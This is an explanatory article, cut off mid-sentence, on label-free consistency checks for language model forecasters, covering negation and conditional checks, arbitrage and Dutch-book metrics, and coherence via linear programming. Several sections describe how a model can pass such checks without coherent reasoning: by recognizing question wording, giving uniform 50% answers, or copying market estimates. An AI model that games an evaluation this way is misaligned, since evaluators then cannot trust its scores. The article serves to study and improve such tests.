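# How language models can pass consistency checks without reasoning coherently

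## What a consistency check tests when there is no answer key

A consistency check tests a language model on questions whose answers nobody can yet verify. The tester asks the model several logically related questions and checks whether its answers meet a condition that any correct set of answers must meet. For example, a model that gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow should give a 70% chance of no rain, and the tester can check that the two figures add up to 100% without waiting for the weather. Researchers call such a test label-free because the tester can score it without a list of true answers.

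A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to a prompt, the text it is given, with text of its own. A session is one exchange with the model, during which it can draw on everything that came earlier in the exchange. A new session starts without any of that earlier text.

Forecasting shows most clearly why label-free tests are needed. In this literature, a forecaster is a model, or a system built on one, that gives each question a probability from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 has a squared gap of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower scores are better. For reference, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large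 language models predict the future?*, give a score of 0.25 for a forecaster that always answers 50% and 0 for perfect prediction.

A Brier score compares forecasts with outcomes, so a forecast about 2035 can't be scored until 2035. Testers can use old questions with known outcomes instead, but *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is hard to do well when nobody outside the developer knows what was in the training data, because the model may have read what happened. Some kinds of question also have no suitable past cases.

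Expert opinion is a weaker standard for judging a model's forecasts than it used to be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by the summer of 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. In a more direct comparison, described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. When an expert and a model now disagree about 2035, the disagreement alone gives little reason to think the model is the one that is wrong.

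### The general form of a check

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a general form that covers forecasts and much else. A check has two parts: a relation R among questions, and a relation S among answers. The tester chooses them so that, for any questions x₁, …, xₙ,

if R(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then S(y₁, …, yₙ) holds,

where y₁, …, yₙ are the true answers, known or unknown. The model passes on a given set of questions if its own answers also satisfy S.

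In one of their forecasting pairs, the first question is whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and the second is whether half or less of it will be. R is negation, since each question covers exactly the cases the other leaves out. S is the requirement that the two answers sum to 1. The true answers, written as 1 and 0, satisfy S because exactly one question will resolve to yes. Answers taken from a single probability distribution also satisfy it, because the distribution divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes and every outcome falls under exactly one of the two questions. Probabilities that could all come from a single distribution are coherent. Answers of 0.3 and 0.7 pass this check, but answers of 0.3 and 0.5 fail it because they sum to 0.8.

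S can also be an inequality. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The answers being checked don't have to be probabilities. Fluri and colleagues asked the model GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. The check can detect this inconsistency even if lawyers disagree about whether any one of those suspects deserved bail.

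Testers usually ask each question in a separate session. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) does this to imitate ordinary use, in which different people ask different questions and the model has no access to its other answers. If both questions were in one prompt, the model could fit its second answer to its first, and a pass would not show that its separate answers are consistent. Testers also allow some tolerance, since a model may answer 48% one time and 50% the next. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failure at answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a negation pair.

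### Why a failure proves more than a pass

True answers always satisfy S, so a single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which. With 0.3 and 0.5 on the Senate pair, either estimate or both may be bad.

This proof depends on the relation R being correct. If two questions that the tester takes for paraphrases describe slightly different events, different answers to them may both be right. Fluri and colleagues generated paraphrases with GPT-4 and reviewed them by hand, but acknowledge that some unsound pairs may remain. A model that gives different answers to the same question is wrong at least once, but the cause may be random variation rather than how it handles the relation. To estimate this effect, Fluri and colleagues asked the models identical questions four times each and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations on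 their paraphrase check.

Passing the check, by contrast, does not show that the answers are correct. On the Senate pair, any two probabilities that sum to 1 pass, including 0.01 and 0.99 in either order, so the check cannot distinguish a good estimate from a terrible one. Under the heading "false negatives", Fluri and colleagues warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs" and that passing simple checks would not justify absolute trust in future models.

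The warning resembles the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never establish that none remain. A consistency check establishes even less than an ordinary test. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes that an ordinary test does prove a program correct for the inputs it covers, because the tester knows the right outputs. A model can pass a consistency check and still be wrong on the questions it answered.

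Models often give consistent answers that are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, many of them from professional exams, along with versions that were reworded, translated, given reordered options, or altered in other ways. They scored how much the answers agreed across versions, from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had an agreement score of 0.8 or higher, and in more than three-quarters of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Still, high-agreement answers were wrong less often, about 6% of the time, compared with about 34% for the rest. Passing a consistency check can therefore make an answer more likely to be right, but it doesn't prove that the answer is right. How much more likely has to be measured in each setting, using an answer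 key for at least a sample of questions.

### From software testing to chess engines

The idea is older than language models. In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed working around this by deriving new test inputs from old ones. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads. Checking that a route is the shortest may be as hard as finding it, but the tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug.

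Chen and colleagues chose the swap because such programs often update distances incorrectly while extending a partial route, and they guessed that a program with this fault would probably make a different mistake when it started from the other end. A program with a bug that distorted both directions equally would still pass. They also noted that in program checking, a related technique, a rejected output is definitely incorrect, but an accepted one may still be wrong.

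Metamorphic testing has since become a standard way to test software without oracles, including language models. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two. It defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of correct behaviour across several inputs. For example, a program that labels the mood of a sentence should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) repeats the old caution that software may still have faults when testing finds no violations, and adds that some violations arise because the relation does not apply to the inputs.

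Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as a form of metamorphic testing for cases where humans cannot determine the correct answer, not just cases where it is hard to obtain. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). No human can reliably say whether a given rating is right, but an amateur can see that certain positions must have equal ratings.

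They used four such rules. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights does not change its value. Any position keeps its value for the player to move when White and Black exchange set-ups. Playing the only legal move cannot change the value, and playing the engine's own recommended move should change it very little. The table gives the share of positions on which Leela's two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

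| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, at 0.09% of 200,000 positions, or about 180. The 20.2% and 0.4% figures are hard to compare directly because the tests used different methods and different kinds of positions. For rotations and reflections, the researchers made seven altered copies of each board and recorded the largest gap. These boards were random, pawnless arrangements that seldom occur in play. For the colour swap, they compared only one copy of each position, and the positions came from a database of real games.

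Leela became more consistent when it searched further ahead. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a replication study in which deeper search made Stockfish, another top engine, much more consistent, and in every position the discrepancies vanished beyond a certain depth. A violation by a chess engine may therefore mean only that it stopped calculating early.

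Hu and colleagues gave six language models from late 2025 chess positions in the text notation that chess software uses. They rotated 500 pawnless positions and kept only pairs that Stockfish rated nearly the same. No model rated the two positions within three pawns' worth of each other on more than 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal. The models' output depended on how a position was written as well as on the position itself, so answers that should have agreed did not. The written form can also make a model's answers agree when its understanding of the subject would not support that agreement.

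### Passing by recognition

A model passes a consistency check by recognition when its answers agree because features of the questions reveal which relation is being tested, and the agreement disappears on logically equivalent questions that lack those features. The first condition concerns the cause of the agreement, while the second is something a tester can observe.

The Senate pair can illustrate both. "Over half" and "less than or equal to half" are common opposites, and a model could recognize that wording, recover the opposite question, estimate its probability and subtract from 1. Suppose the second question is instead whether men will hold at least 50 of the 100 seats. If every seat is filled and every senator is either a man or a woman, this is equivalent to the original second question. A model that passed by recognizing the wording might treat it as a new question about men in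 politics and answer 0.9, even though it gave 0.3 to the question about women.

A model that reasons coherently would have some estimate of how likely different numbers of women in the Senate are in 2035. It would base each answer on that estimate, so its answers would agree under either wording. Careful human forecasters also subtract from 1, so doing so is not a fault in itself. But if a model is only recognizing familiar wording, its answers stop agreeing when the wording is unfamiliar. A tester cannot tell the two cases apart from the original pair of answers, which may be 0.3 and 0.7 in both. Andrews and Sarkar make a related point when they describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything one could call its beliefs.

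Degenerate answers satisfy a check whatever the question is about. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check. It would still pass if the tester rewrote every question, because its answer doesn't depend on the question. Rewording therefore exposes a model that passes by recognizing the questions, but not one that gives degenerate answers.

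A model can also pass by luck. Suppose it picked its two answers to a negation pair independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Their sum would fall within 0.1 of 1 about 19% of the time, and an inequality such as the World Cup example would hold half the time. Passing every pair by luck becomes unlikely as the number of pairs grows, but a model that recognizes the pairs can keep passing as long as the questions contain the same cues.

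A model can do all this without intending to or recognizing the exchange as a test. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, could teach a model to give complementary numbers whenever questions are phrased as opposites, much as a pupil learns that certain words in a sum mean "subtract". Bastani and colleagues found a comparable shortcut in forecasting, outside any consistency check. Some of their prompts included the current prediction-market estimate for each question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those estimates, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and ranked first among language models on market questions. Because prediction markets are accurate, forecasts copied from them were accurate too. A separate leaderboard used prompts without the market estimates, so the models had to produce their own forecasts.

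## The main checks and how violations are measured

The Senate pair tests negation, one of ten relations that Paleka and colleagues use to check forecasters. The table gives the condition for each. F is the forecaster's probability, and F(Q given P) is its answer when asked how likely Q is if P happens. "P or Q" includes the case where both happen. The examples all come from one weather forecast, in which P is rain on Saturday, Q is rain on Sunday and R is rain on Monday.

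| Check | Condition | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | Rain on Saturday 40%, no rain on Saturday 60% |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P′), where P′ is P in other words | "Will it rain on Saturday?" 40%, "Will Saturday see any rain?" 40% |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(W), where W must happen if P does | Rain on Saturday 40%, rain at some point in the weekend 60% |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | Saturday 40%, Sunday 50%, at least one day 60%, both days 30% |
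| And | F(P and Q) is no more than the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and no less than F(P) + F(Q) − 1 or 0 | Both days 30%, which lies between 0% and 40% |
| Or | F(P or Q) is no less than the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and no more than F(P) + F(Q) or 1 | At least one day 60%, which lies between 50% and 90% |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | At least one day 60%, Saturday 40%, Sunday only 20% |
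| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 40% × 75% = 30% |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 40% × 75% × 50% = 15% |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 40% = 60% × 50% + 20% × 50% |

The figures for the two weekend days come from a single distribution: a 30% chance of rain on both days, 10% on Saturday only, 20% on Sunday only and 40% on neither. Answers calculated from those four numbers pass every check on the two days.

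Seven of the conditions are equations. The other three (Consequence, And and Or) are inequalities, which are easier to satisfy. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on Saturday and a 50% chance on Sunday, any answer from 0% to 40% for rain on both days passes And. If it also gives a 75% chance of rain on Sunday given rain on Saturday, only an answer of 30% for both days passes Cond.

The actual test questions are often less closely related than the weather on two days. One ExpEvidence group asks whether the global space industry will have annual revenues above $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The tester asks this again supposing that the Democrats gain a majority in the US House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms, and once more supposing that they do not. The tester also asks how likely that majority is. A forecaster that treats the two subjects as unrelated can give the same revenue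 probability all three times, and it will then pass the check whatever probability it gives for the majority.

### Rules about time

Some checks compare answers about different dates. Fluri and colleagues asked models to forecast quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest, which cannot fall, and the men's 100-metre world record, which cannot rise. They wrote 50 such questions and asked each one about five different years between 2025 and 2040. Their violation score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is a rank correlation that equals 1 when the five forecasts are in the right order and −1 when the order is exactly reversed. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts lowers ρ to 0.9 and gives a score of 0.05, far below their threshold of 0.2 for a strong violation. Even so, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4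 on 16%. The score depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a record that gets slower by a hundredth of a second counts as much as one that gets slower by a full second.

A different rule applies when a forecaster answers the same question at different times. Its probability may change as news arrives, but today's probability must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose a model gives a committee a 50% chance of approving a bill, and would give the bill a 70% chance of becoming law after an approval and a 10% chance after a rejection. Its probability today that the bill becomes law must then be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. An answer of 60% today would be too high, because the model's answers after the committee's decision would average 40%.

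ExpEvidence applies the same arithmetic to conditional answers that the model gives today. Testing the rule on later answers is harder because a single change rarely breaks it. A move from 40% to 70% is consistent with the rule if the chance of a move in the other direction balances it. *Martingale Score* (2025) therefore compares a model's probabilities before and after it reasons about each of many questions, and fits a line that predicts the change from the starting probability. If the rule holds, the line has a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high starting probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. The slope misses some violations, because a model that raised every forecast by five points would break the rule but still have a slope of zero.

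*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the rule to a model that generates a sequence of answers, each conditional on the earlier ones. If θₙ denotes the model's probabilities after n answers, the rule requires that, for any n and k, the expected value of θₙ₊ₖ given the first n answers is θₙ. The model receives no outside information between answers, so a predictable drift has no justification. When the condition holds, the probabilities converge to a limit, which the paper treats as the model's final belief.

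### Measuring a violation by the profit it allows

A tester also has to decide how bad each violation is. For negation, Fluri and colleagues used the absolute difference between F(P) and 1 − F(not P). By that measure, answers of 0.5 and 0.6 are as bad as answers of 0.89 and 0.01, because each pair adds up to a number 0.1 away from 1. Paleka and colleagues find this counter-intuitive. In the second pair, the model has put the chance that the event does not happen at both 11% and 1%, an elevenfold disagreement.

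Their alternative, the arbitrage metric, is based on betting. Suppose a bookmaker uses the model's probabilities as prices, so that a bet paying 1 if P happens costs 0.5 and a bet paying 1 if P does not happen costs 0.6. A trader can sell the bookmaker both bets for 1.10 and will pay out exactly 1. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's stated probabilities that guarantees the bookmaker a loss. If the prices never moved, the trader could make an infinite profit from any incoherent pair by repeating the bets.

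Paleka and colleagues therefore replace the bookmaker with a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that changes its prices as others trade. Someone who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p′ gains

log p′ − log p₀ if the event happens, and

log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not,

where log is the natural logarithm. The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the questions in a group.

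For negation, let a be the model's probability for P and b its probability for not-P. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p. (New prices that did not sum to 1 could not guarantee more, because the logarithm is concave.) Adding the gains on the two questions gives a total profit of

2 log p − log[a(1 − b)] if P happens, and

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b] if it does not.

Raising p increases the profit if P happens and reduces it if P does not, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two amounts are equal. That is where p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b)] / √[(1 − a)b]. Putting this value of p back into either line gives the metric:

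V(a, b) = −2 log( √[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b] ).

When a + b = 1, the two square roots are a and 1 − a, so they sum to 1 and V is 0. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are √0.2 ≈ 0.4472 and √0.3 ≈ 0.5477, which sum to 0.9949, so V ≈ 0.0102. The trader earns this amount by moving the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551. Paleka and colleagues use this pair to set their failure threshold at a V of 0.01, which they apply to all ten checks.

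Small gaps get very low scores under this metric. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51 score about 0.0001, roughly one-hundredth of the score for 0.5 and 0.6, where the gap is ten times as large. The metric penalizes gaps much more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057, more than five times the score for 0.5 and 0.6.

Paleka and colleagues also use a metric they call frequentist. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports how often each event occurs. The sampling error in its answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n for an event of probability p. The metric measures how far a group of answers misses its condition, relative to the error such a forecaster would make. They set the failure threshold using n = 400 and a 99% confidence level, so answers of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass.

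They applied both metrics to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. For each check, they used 200 groups of questions built from forecasting platforms and 300 built from news articles. The table shows how often the arbitrage metric reached the failure threshold.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
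| AndOr | 65% | 57% |
| And | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% |
| But | 60% | 63% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% |

o1-mini failed Paraphrase about as often as Negation. Paraphrase requires no calculation, only the same answer to the same question, so the failures on negation may have come from unstable estimates more than from any difficulty in subtracting from 1. The low rates for Consequence and And partly reflect how much room an inequality leaves. The metric matters too: under the frequentist metric, o1-mini failed But on about 80% of groups instead of about 60%.

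These rates are now mainly of historical interest. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) cite a comparison with human judges in which the later model GPT-5 satisfied the negation condition almost perfectly. In their own experiment, two measures ranked the models differently. They used 160 texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels, and asked two models whether each label applied and whether it did not. One was Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, which they asked to write out its probabilities.

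The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Across 480 such pairs, Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average and Qwen's by 0.122. Jev was off by more than 0.1 on 19.0% of pairs, compared with 11.9% for Qwen, but Qwen's errors were much larger when they occurred. Li and colleagues also counted pairs in which both answers fell on the same side of 50%, since a program that acts on anything above 50% would then accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. This happened on 32 pairs for Jev and 57 for Qwen. To allow for random variation, they asked Jev every question twice. Its average violation was about five times what that variation alone would produce.

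Measures can also differ on how much a model has improved. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on the ten checks for a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after forecasting training. Violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage metric but by only 4% on the frequentist one.

### Guaranteed profit and the nearest coherent forecast

Fixing the prices and capping the total stake also keeps the trader's profit finite. The resulting measure works for any set of events whose logical relations the tester knows. It rests on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, who showed in the 1930s that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposed using the theorem to evaluate and train language models.

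Take events E₁, …, Eₙ to which the model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The tester first lists the atoms, which are the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Rain on Saturday and rain on Sunday give four atoms: both, Saturday only, Sunday only and neither. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it does not. A trader who places a stake bᵢ on event i pays bᵢpᵢ and receives bᵢ if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The guaranteed profit is the largest number t for which some choice of stakes satisfies

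b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t for every atom j, and

|b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The left side of the upper line is the trader's profit if atom j occurs, so t is the worst-case profit. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. If the optimal t is zero, the model's probabilities are coherent. Andrews points out that no further coherence test on the same answers could then find a violation.

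In one example, Andrews and Sarkar asked a model for the probability that the next day's stock return, measured in standard deviations, would fall in each of three ranges. It gave 0.4000 for −1 to 0, 0.3833 for 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for −1 to 1. The two parts sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. A trader can buy one-third of a bet on each part and sell one-third of a bet on the whole. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader receives one-third on one of the parts and pays out one-third on the whole. Otherwise no bet pays. Either way, the trader keeps one-third of 0.0334, or about 0.011.

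The same number measures how far the model's answers are from being coherent. Raising each part by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 gives about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, which fit together, and no smaller adjustment would be enough. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this holds in general:

guaranteed profit = the smallest possible value, over all coherent forecasts q, of the largest gap |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

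The proof first replaces the worst atom with the worst probability distribution over atoms. For any stakes, both give the same profit, because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged. By the minimax theorem, the result is also the same if the distribution is chosen first and the trader then picks the best stakes against it. If the distribution gives event i probability qᵢ and the model's answer is pᵢ, the trader's expected profit is the sum of bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). With a total stake of 1, the trader does best by putting all of it on the event with the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, and earns that gap. The distribution that minimizes the trader's profit is therefore the coherent forecast closest to the model's answers.

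The arbitrage metric also measures a distance. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) states that, for market makers in general, the most profit a trader can guarantee is the divergence between the quoted prices and the nearest coherent prices. For a logarithmic market maker, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is especially sensitive when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

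Guaranteed profit is 0.05 for answers of 0.5 and 0.6 and also for answers of 0.89 and 0.01, so it has the feature that Paleka and colleagues disliked in the plain gap. When a set contains several unrelated inconsistencies, it reflects only the worst one, because spreading the stake over all of them earns no more than putting it on the worst. The arbitrage metric instead adds up the profit from every question. Guaranteed profit is easy to interpret, though. The most coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested allowed an average profit of about 0.002 per set of 14 questions, the same as a negation pair summing to 1.004.

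### Why every small check can pass while the whole fails

The linear program can find inconsistencies that no check on two events would reveal. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three bills a 50% chance of passing, and gives each pair a 0% chance of both passing. The forecasts for any two bills are consistent, but the forecasts for all three are not, because the chance that at least one bill passes would be 150%.

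The forecaster's answers about any two of the bills are consistent. For A and B, they match a distribution in which A alone passes half the time and B alone passes the other half. The forecaster would therefore pass the And, AndOr, But and Cond checks. It would also pass CondCond, the only check in the table that involves three base events, if it gave 0 to all three bills passing, because both sides of the equation would be 0. But if no two bills can pass together, the chance that one of the three passes is the sum of their separate chances, which is 1.5, and a probability can't exceed 1.

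A trader can exploit this by selling one-sixth of a bet on each bill at 0.5 and buying one-sixth of a bet on each pair at 0. The total stake is 1, and the profit depends only on how many bills pass.

| Bills that pass | Profit on the single bills | Profit on the pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/12 | 0 | 3/12 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 2 | −1/12 | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| 3 | −3/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 |

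The trader always makes at least 1/12. No other set of bets can guarantee more, because a coherent forecast, with 5/12 for each bill and 1/12 for each pair, lies exactly 1/12 away. This forecast corresponds to a 1/4 chance that each bill passes alone and a 1/12 chance that each pair passes without the third.

A tester would find the inconsistency only by checking all six answers together, because any five of them are consistent. Without the forecast for C, for example, the other five could all hold if C never passes and exactly one of A and B does. Without the forecast for B and C together, the other five could all hold if either A passes alone or B and C both pass.

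The same structure can occur in ordinary data. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who supposes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and then finds each gene in 60% of patients. The figures for any two of the genes are compatible with the hypothesis, but the figures for all three together are not, because patients would have 1.8 of the genes on average and the hypothesis requires at least 2.

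In real models too, errors that look small in pairs can add up across a larger set. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the probabilities Jev gave to a statement and its negation summed to 1.054 on average. Its probabilities for the three labels, exactly one of which applies to each text, summed to 1.14.

### The cost of checking everything

Testers could avoid this problem by putting every answer into one linear program, but its size can grow very quickly. If n events have no logical connection, there are 2ⁿ atoms, so ten events give 1,024 atoms and fifty give more than a quadrillion. Andrews notes that the time needed to solve the program is polynomial in the number of atoms and events, which helps only when there are few atoms. Andrews and Sarkar limited the number of atoms by dividing each day's return into four ranges. One day then has 4 atoms, from which they could form 14 events,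 and four days have 256 atoms.

A cleverer method might avoid listing the atoms, but checking coherence is hard in general. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies how to decide whether any probability distribution fits a given list of logical statements and their probabilities. Finger explains that this is the same problem as checking coherence, and that it is NP-complete. A coherent set of answers always has a short proof of its coherence, because if any distribution fits k probabilities, one does so using at most k + 1 atoms, but finding those atoms is hard. When every stated probability is 1, the task is to decide whether a list of logical statements can all be true at once. A method that solved every case in polynomial time would make every other problem in NP solvable in polynomial time too.

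NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real sets of questions are easier. Kroer and colleagues worked with a prediction market on a 63-game basketball tournament, which had 2⁶³ possible outcomes. They used an integer-programming solver to generate outcomes only as needed. The full calculation was sometimes too slow, so they also used a faster method that enforces a limited list of linear rules. Prices can satisfy every rule on such a list and still allow a guaranteed profit.

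Tests of language models usually make a similar compromise and check small groups of questions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes this as limiting the trader to bets on at most k related statements. The trader's guaranteed profit never falls as k rises, and it reaches its full value once k covers every statement. For any fixed k, the time needed is polynomial in the number of statements, but it can still be long. A set of 100 questions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, but about 1.2 billion groups of six, the size needed to expose the inconsistency in the forecasts about the three bills. Paleka and colleagues use groups of two to four questions.

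## Answers that pass because they are uninformative, extreme or about something else

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, although its answers give no information about any event. The table shows each condition with 0.5 substituted for every probability.

| Check | With every answer at 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
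| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| AndOr | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | Pass |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
| ExpEvidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | Pass |
| But | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the answer is 0.5 | Fail |
| Cond | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the answer is 0.5 | Fail |
| CondCond | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, but the answer is 0.5 | Fail |

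The answers to the AndOr, And and Or checks are all consistent with a 50% chance of rain on both days and a 50% chance of rain on neither. The probability of rain on Sunday but not Saturday would then be 0%, and the probability of rain on Sunday given rain on Saturday would be 100%. The But and Cond checks include these two probabilities, and 50% is wrong for both.

The three failures are large. For Cond, let a be the probability of P, b the probability of Q given P, and c the probability of both. Paleka and colleagues show that the arbitrage metric is then

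V = −2 log( √(abc) + √[(1 − ab)(1 − c)] ).

If all three probabilities are 0.5, the square roots are about 0.354 and 0.612, so V ≈ 0.069, roughly seven times the failure threshold. The same method gives about 0.170 and 0.186 for the But and CondCond checks.

However, the 50% forecaster's average score over the ten checks is only about 0.042, because its seven passes count as zero. The average for o1-mini was 0.06, so a tester who ranked forecasters by overall average would place the uninformative 50% forecaster above o1-mini.

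A different set of events reverses the ranking. If a forecaster gives 50% to each of the four stock-return ranges that Andrews and Sarkar used, its probabilities add up to 200%. A trader can sell it a quarter of a bet on each range, collect 0.5, pay out 0.25 on whichever range occurs, and keep 0.25. That is more than the average profit of 0.199 allowed by Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of their 15 models.

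A slightly more sophisticated forecaster, which ignores the subject of each question but reads the logical words, would avoid all of these failures. It answers 50% to a plain question or a conditional one, 25% to "both" or to "Q but not P", 75% to "at least one", and 12.5% to "all three". These are the correct probabilities for independent fair coin flips, so they pass all ten checks exactly. On the stock returns, it could give 25% to each range. Such a forecaster passes by recognition in the strict sense, because it would answer 50% to a joint event described without the word "both".

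### Certainty about a single outcome

Complete certainty, the opposite extreme, is harder to catch. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster is coherent on any set of events if it is certain of one fully specified outcome, such as every stock price rising by exactly 150%.

If the forecaster is certain of atom j, its probability pᵢ for each event i is Mᵢⱼ, the 1 or 0 from the linear program. The trader's profit in atom j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), which is zero because every term is zero. A Dutch book has to make money in every atom, so none exists. This remains true however many events are added, because the forecaster can answer each new question from the same imagined outcome.

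For example, a forecaster that is certain it will rain on Saturday and stay dry on Sunday gives a probability of 1 to rain on Saturday, 0 to rain on Sunday, 0 to rain on both days and 1 to rain on at least one. Cond holds because 1 × 0 = 0. If the tester asks for the probability of another event given rain on Sunday, the checks multiply the answer by 0, so any answer passes.

The problem with this certainty shows only when the outcomes are known. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 1, so a forecaster that is always certain and wrong half the time has a Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

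Extreme answers don't prove that a model passed superficially, because a forecaster that knew the future would also be certain of one outcome, and correctly so. Andrews and Sarkar note that a model that had memorized the stock returns would show no incoherence. A tester has to find out whether the model had grounds for its certainty.

### Near-certainty in small models

Dragonevskiy encountered this problem in September 2026 while testing four open-weight models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and SmolLM3. They had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The test covered 600 groups of related statements, some about real capitals, mountains and rivers and others about invented things. Each question came in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. Dragonevskiy took the probabilities from the model's distribution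 over the first piece of its answer instead of asking it to state a number.

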